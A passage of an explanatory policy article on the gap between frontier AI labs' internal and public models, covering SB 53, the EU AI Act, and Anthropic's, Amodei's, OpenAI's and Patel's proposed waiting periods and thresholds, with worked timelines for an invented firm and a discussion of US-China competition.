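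Patel expects releases to become more of a burden for the leader too. Before a public launch, staff have to build classifiers and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for tasks that matter little for AI research, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from building the next model. If each new model threatened another group of workers, releasing it might also provoke a government reaction that purely internal use would not.

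Companies also have financial and competitive reasons to release their best models. Acharya and Delaney put the cost of training a frontier model at close to $1 billion in 2025, and a company that sells nothing needs investors to pay for that. Anthropic has been listed on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, and Global News describes investors' pressure on the laboratories to keep releasing models. If two companies have similarly capable models, the one that withholds its best may lose customers to the other, including some very large ones. Liberty mentions a report that Meta was spending billions of dollars a year on Claude.

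So far, investors have not obviously punished developers for delaying releases. Anthropic's shares were up about 10% on the day Amodei announced its delays, although a one-day rise in a newly listed company could have many causes. A company far ahead of its rivals probably faces the least pressure to release its models, and any models it kept internal would also matter most.

### What the law requires for internal models

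California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers internal use. As enacted, it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also summarize their assessments of those risks for the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law doesn't limit how long a company may keep a model internal or what research the company may use it for.

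Lawfare notes that some provisions of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Mowshowitz worries that companies could game such risk reports. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that it would submit one document for the law and another "for real".

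In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer puts a model on the EU market. The Act's recitals exclude purely internal use that isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code asks them to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but they don't have to submit their main report on a model until they are about to put it on the market. A developer that never puts a model on the EU market may therefore never have to submit that report.

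According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei supported SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Illinois but had decided by mid-2026 that transparency was no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes five principles for new legislation. One would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

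### The proposals of November and December 2026

Anthropic announced three main steps of its own on 30 November, and some press reports mixed them up. Johnson, for example, describes the six-week delay to pretraining as a delay to a release.

- Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports. Safety research with the model can start as soon as the company approves it for internal use.
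- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and has not set an end date.
- It has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller-scale research continues.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from its training and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 in total. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

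Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait than Anthropic has adopted. During the first 60 to 90 days, no company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen this period substantially. Patel likes the idea but would also let a company use a model to build its successor only after the public had had access to the model for at least 90 days.

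OpenAI's plan relies on capability thresholds rather than waiting periods. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds using log-perplexity and other tests. The company also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

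But the two men don't say who would check that laboratories kept to the limits or what would happen if one broke them. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between OpenAI's plan and Amodei's is who decides, since OpenAI relies on an agreement among laboratories and Amodei relies on the law.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time Anthropic's steps and Amodei's proposed wait would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

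| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it applies to every small improvement in an AI model. Lifland calls this assumption generous and stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. In the same modeling, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

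Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" compared with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. A delay could take away much of Anthropic's lead but hardly change when the industry as a whole develops a dangerous ability.

### One model under each rule

Take Alder, the invented firm from earlier. It finishes training a model on day 0 and needs 60 days to prepare the model for the public. Building a successor takes another 120 days of research with the new model's help, and Alder can't start until the rule allows it. If Alder keeps repeating this cycle, its staff have a better model than the public for the share of time in the last column:

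| Rule | Research starts | Public release | Successor finished | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 120 | 50% |
| Anthropic's 14 days | Day 14 | Day 60 | Day 134 | 45% |
| Amodei's wait, at 60 days | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 180 | 33% |
| Amodei's wait, at 90 days | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 210 | 29% |
| Patel's 90 days in public | Day 150 | Day 60 | Day 270 | 22% |

The pre-release gap is 60 days under every rule. The waiting periods make new models arrive less often, so the public has the best model for a larger share of the time. These delays are upper limits because Alder could continue its research with the previous model while it waited.

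The rules' effects differ more if Alder's safeguards aren't ready and it delays the release until day 150, which lengthens the pre-release gap to 150 days. With no rule or a 14-day wait, Alder finishes the successor before releasing the first model. With a 90-day wait, the successor is still ready on day 210, as before. Under Patel's rule, research can't start until day 240, so the successor isn't ready until day 360.

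If Alder never releases the model, the gap grows without limit. Neither Anthropic's rule nor Amodei's wait would stop Alder from withholding the model or penalize it for doing so. Patel's rule would bar Alder from ever using the unreleased model to build a successor, so it is the only one of the three that gives a company a reason to release.

Patel's rule also has a serious drawback. It gives Alder a reason to release the model too early, because each extra day spent on safeguards delays the successor by a day. This conflicts with Patel's own view that laboratories should take the time to build safeguards. A regulator with the power to block unsafe releases, as Amodei proposes, could reduce the danger of early release.

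A company could also comply in name only by offering a version so expensive or restricted that few people would use it. Patel would accept some differences between the internal and public versions. He would have let Anthropic use Mythos in its research once Fable was public, and he thinks it might make sense for public models to refuse to help with frontier AI research. A regulator would still have to decide how limited the public version could be before it no longer counted as the same model.

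Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would move Alder's next model from day 120 to day 162 at most, without changing when the public got the current one. OpenAI's thresholds could also narrow the difference between internal and public models. If Alder reached a threshold and couldn't show adequate safeguards for going further, its staff would have to keep using the same model, and the public would catch up when Alder released it.

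### Whether American companies can slow down alone

Some critics think all these plans are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei rejects even a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build advanced AI first.

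AI Futures wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a joint slowdown. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. If negotiations failed, the group would want American companies to resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might be a good first step.

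The problem also affects Amodei's more modest aim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. If only American companies slowed down, a one-year delay would put them five months behind, unless Chinese progress slowed as well.

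Chinese AI progress might well slow to some extent. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, and followers that learn from American releases would learn less if those releases came later. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and particularly doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up.
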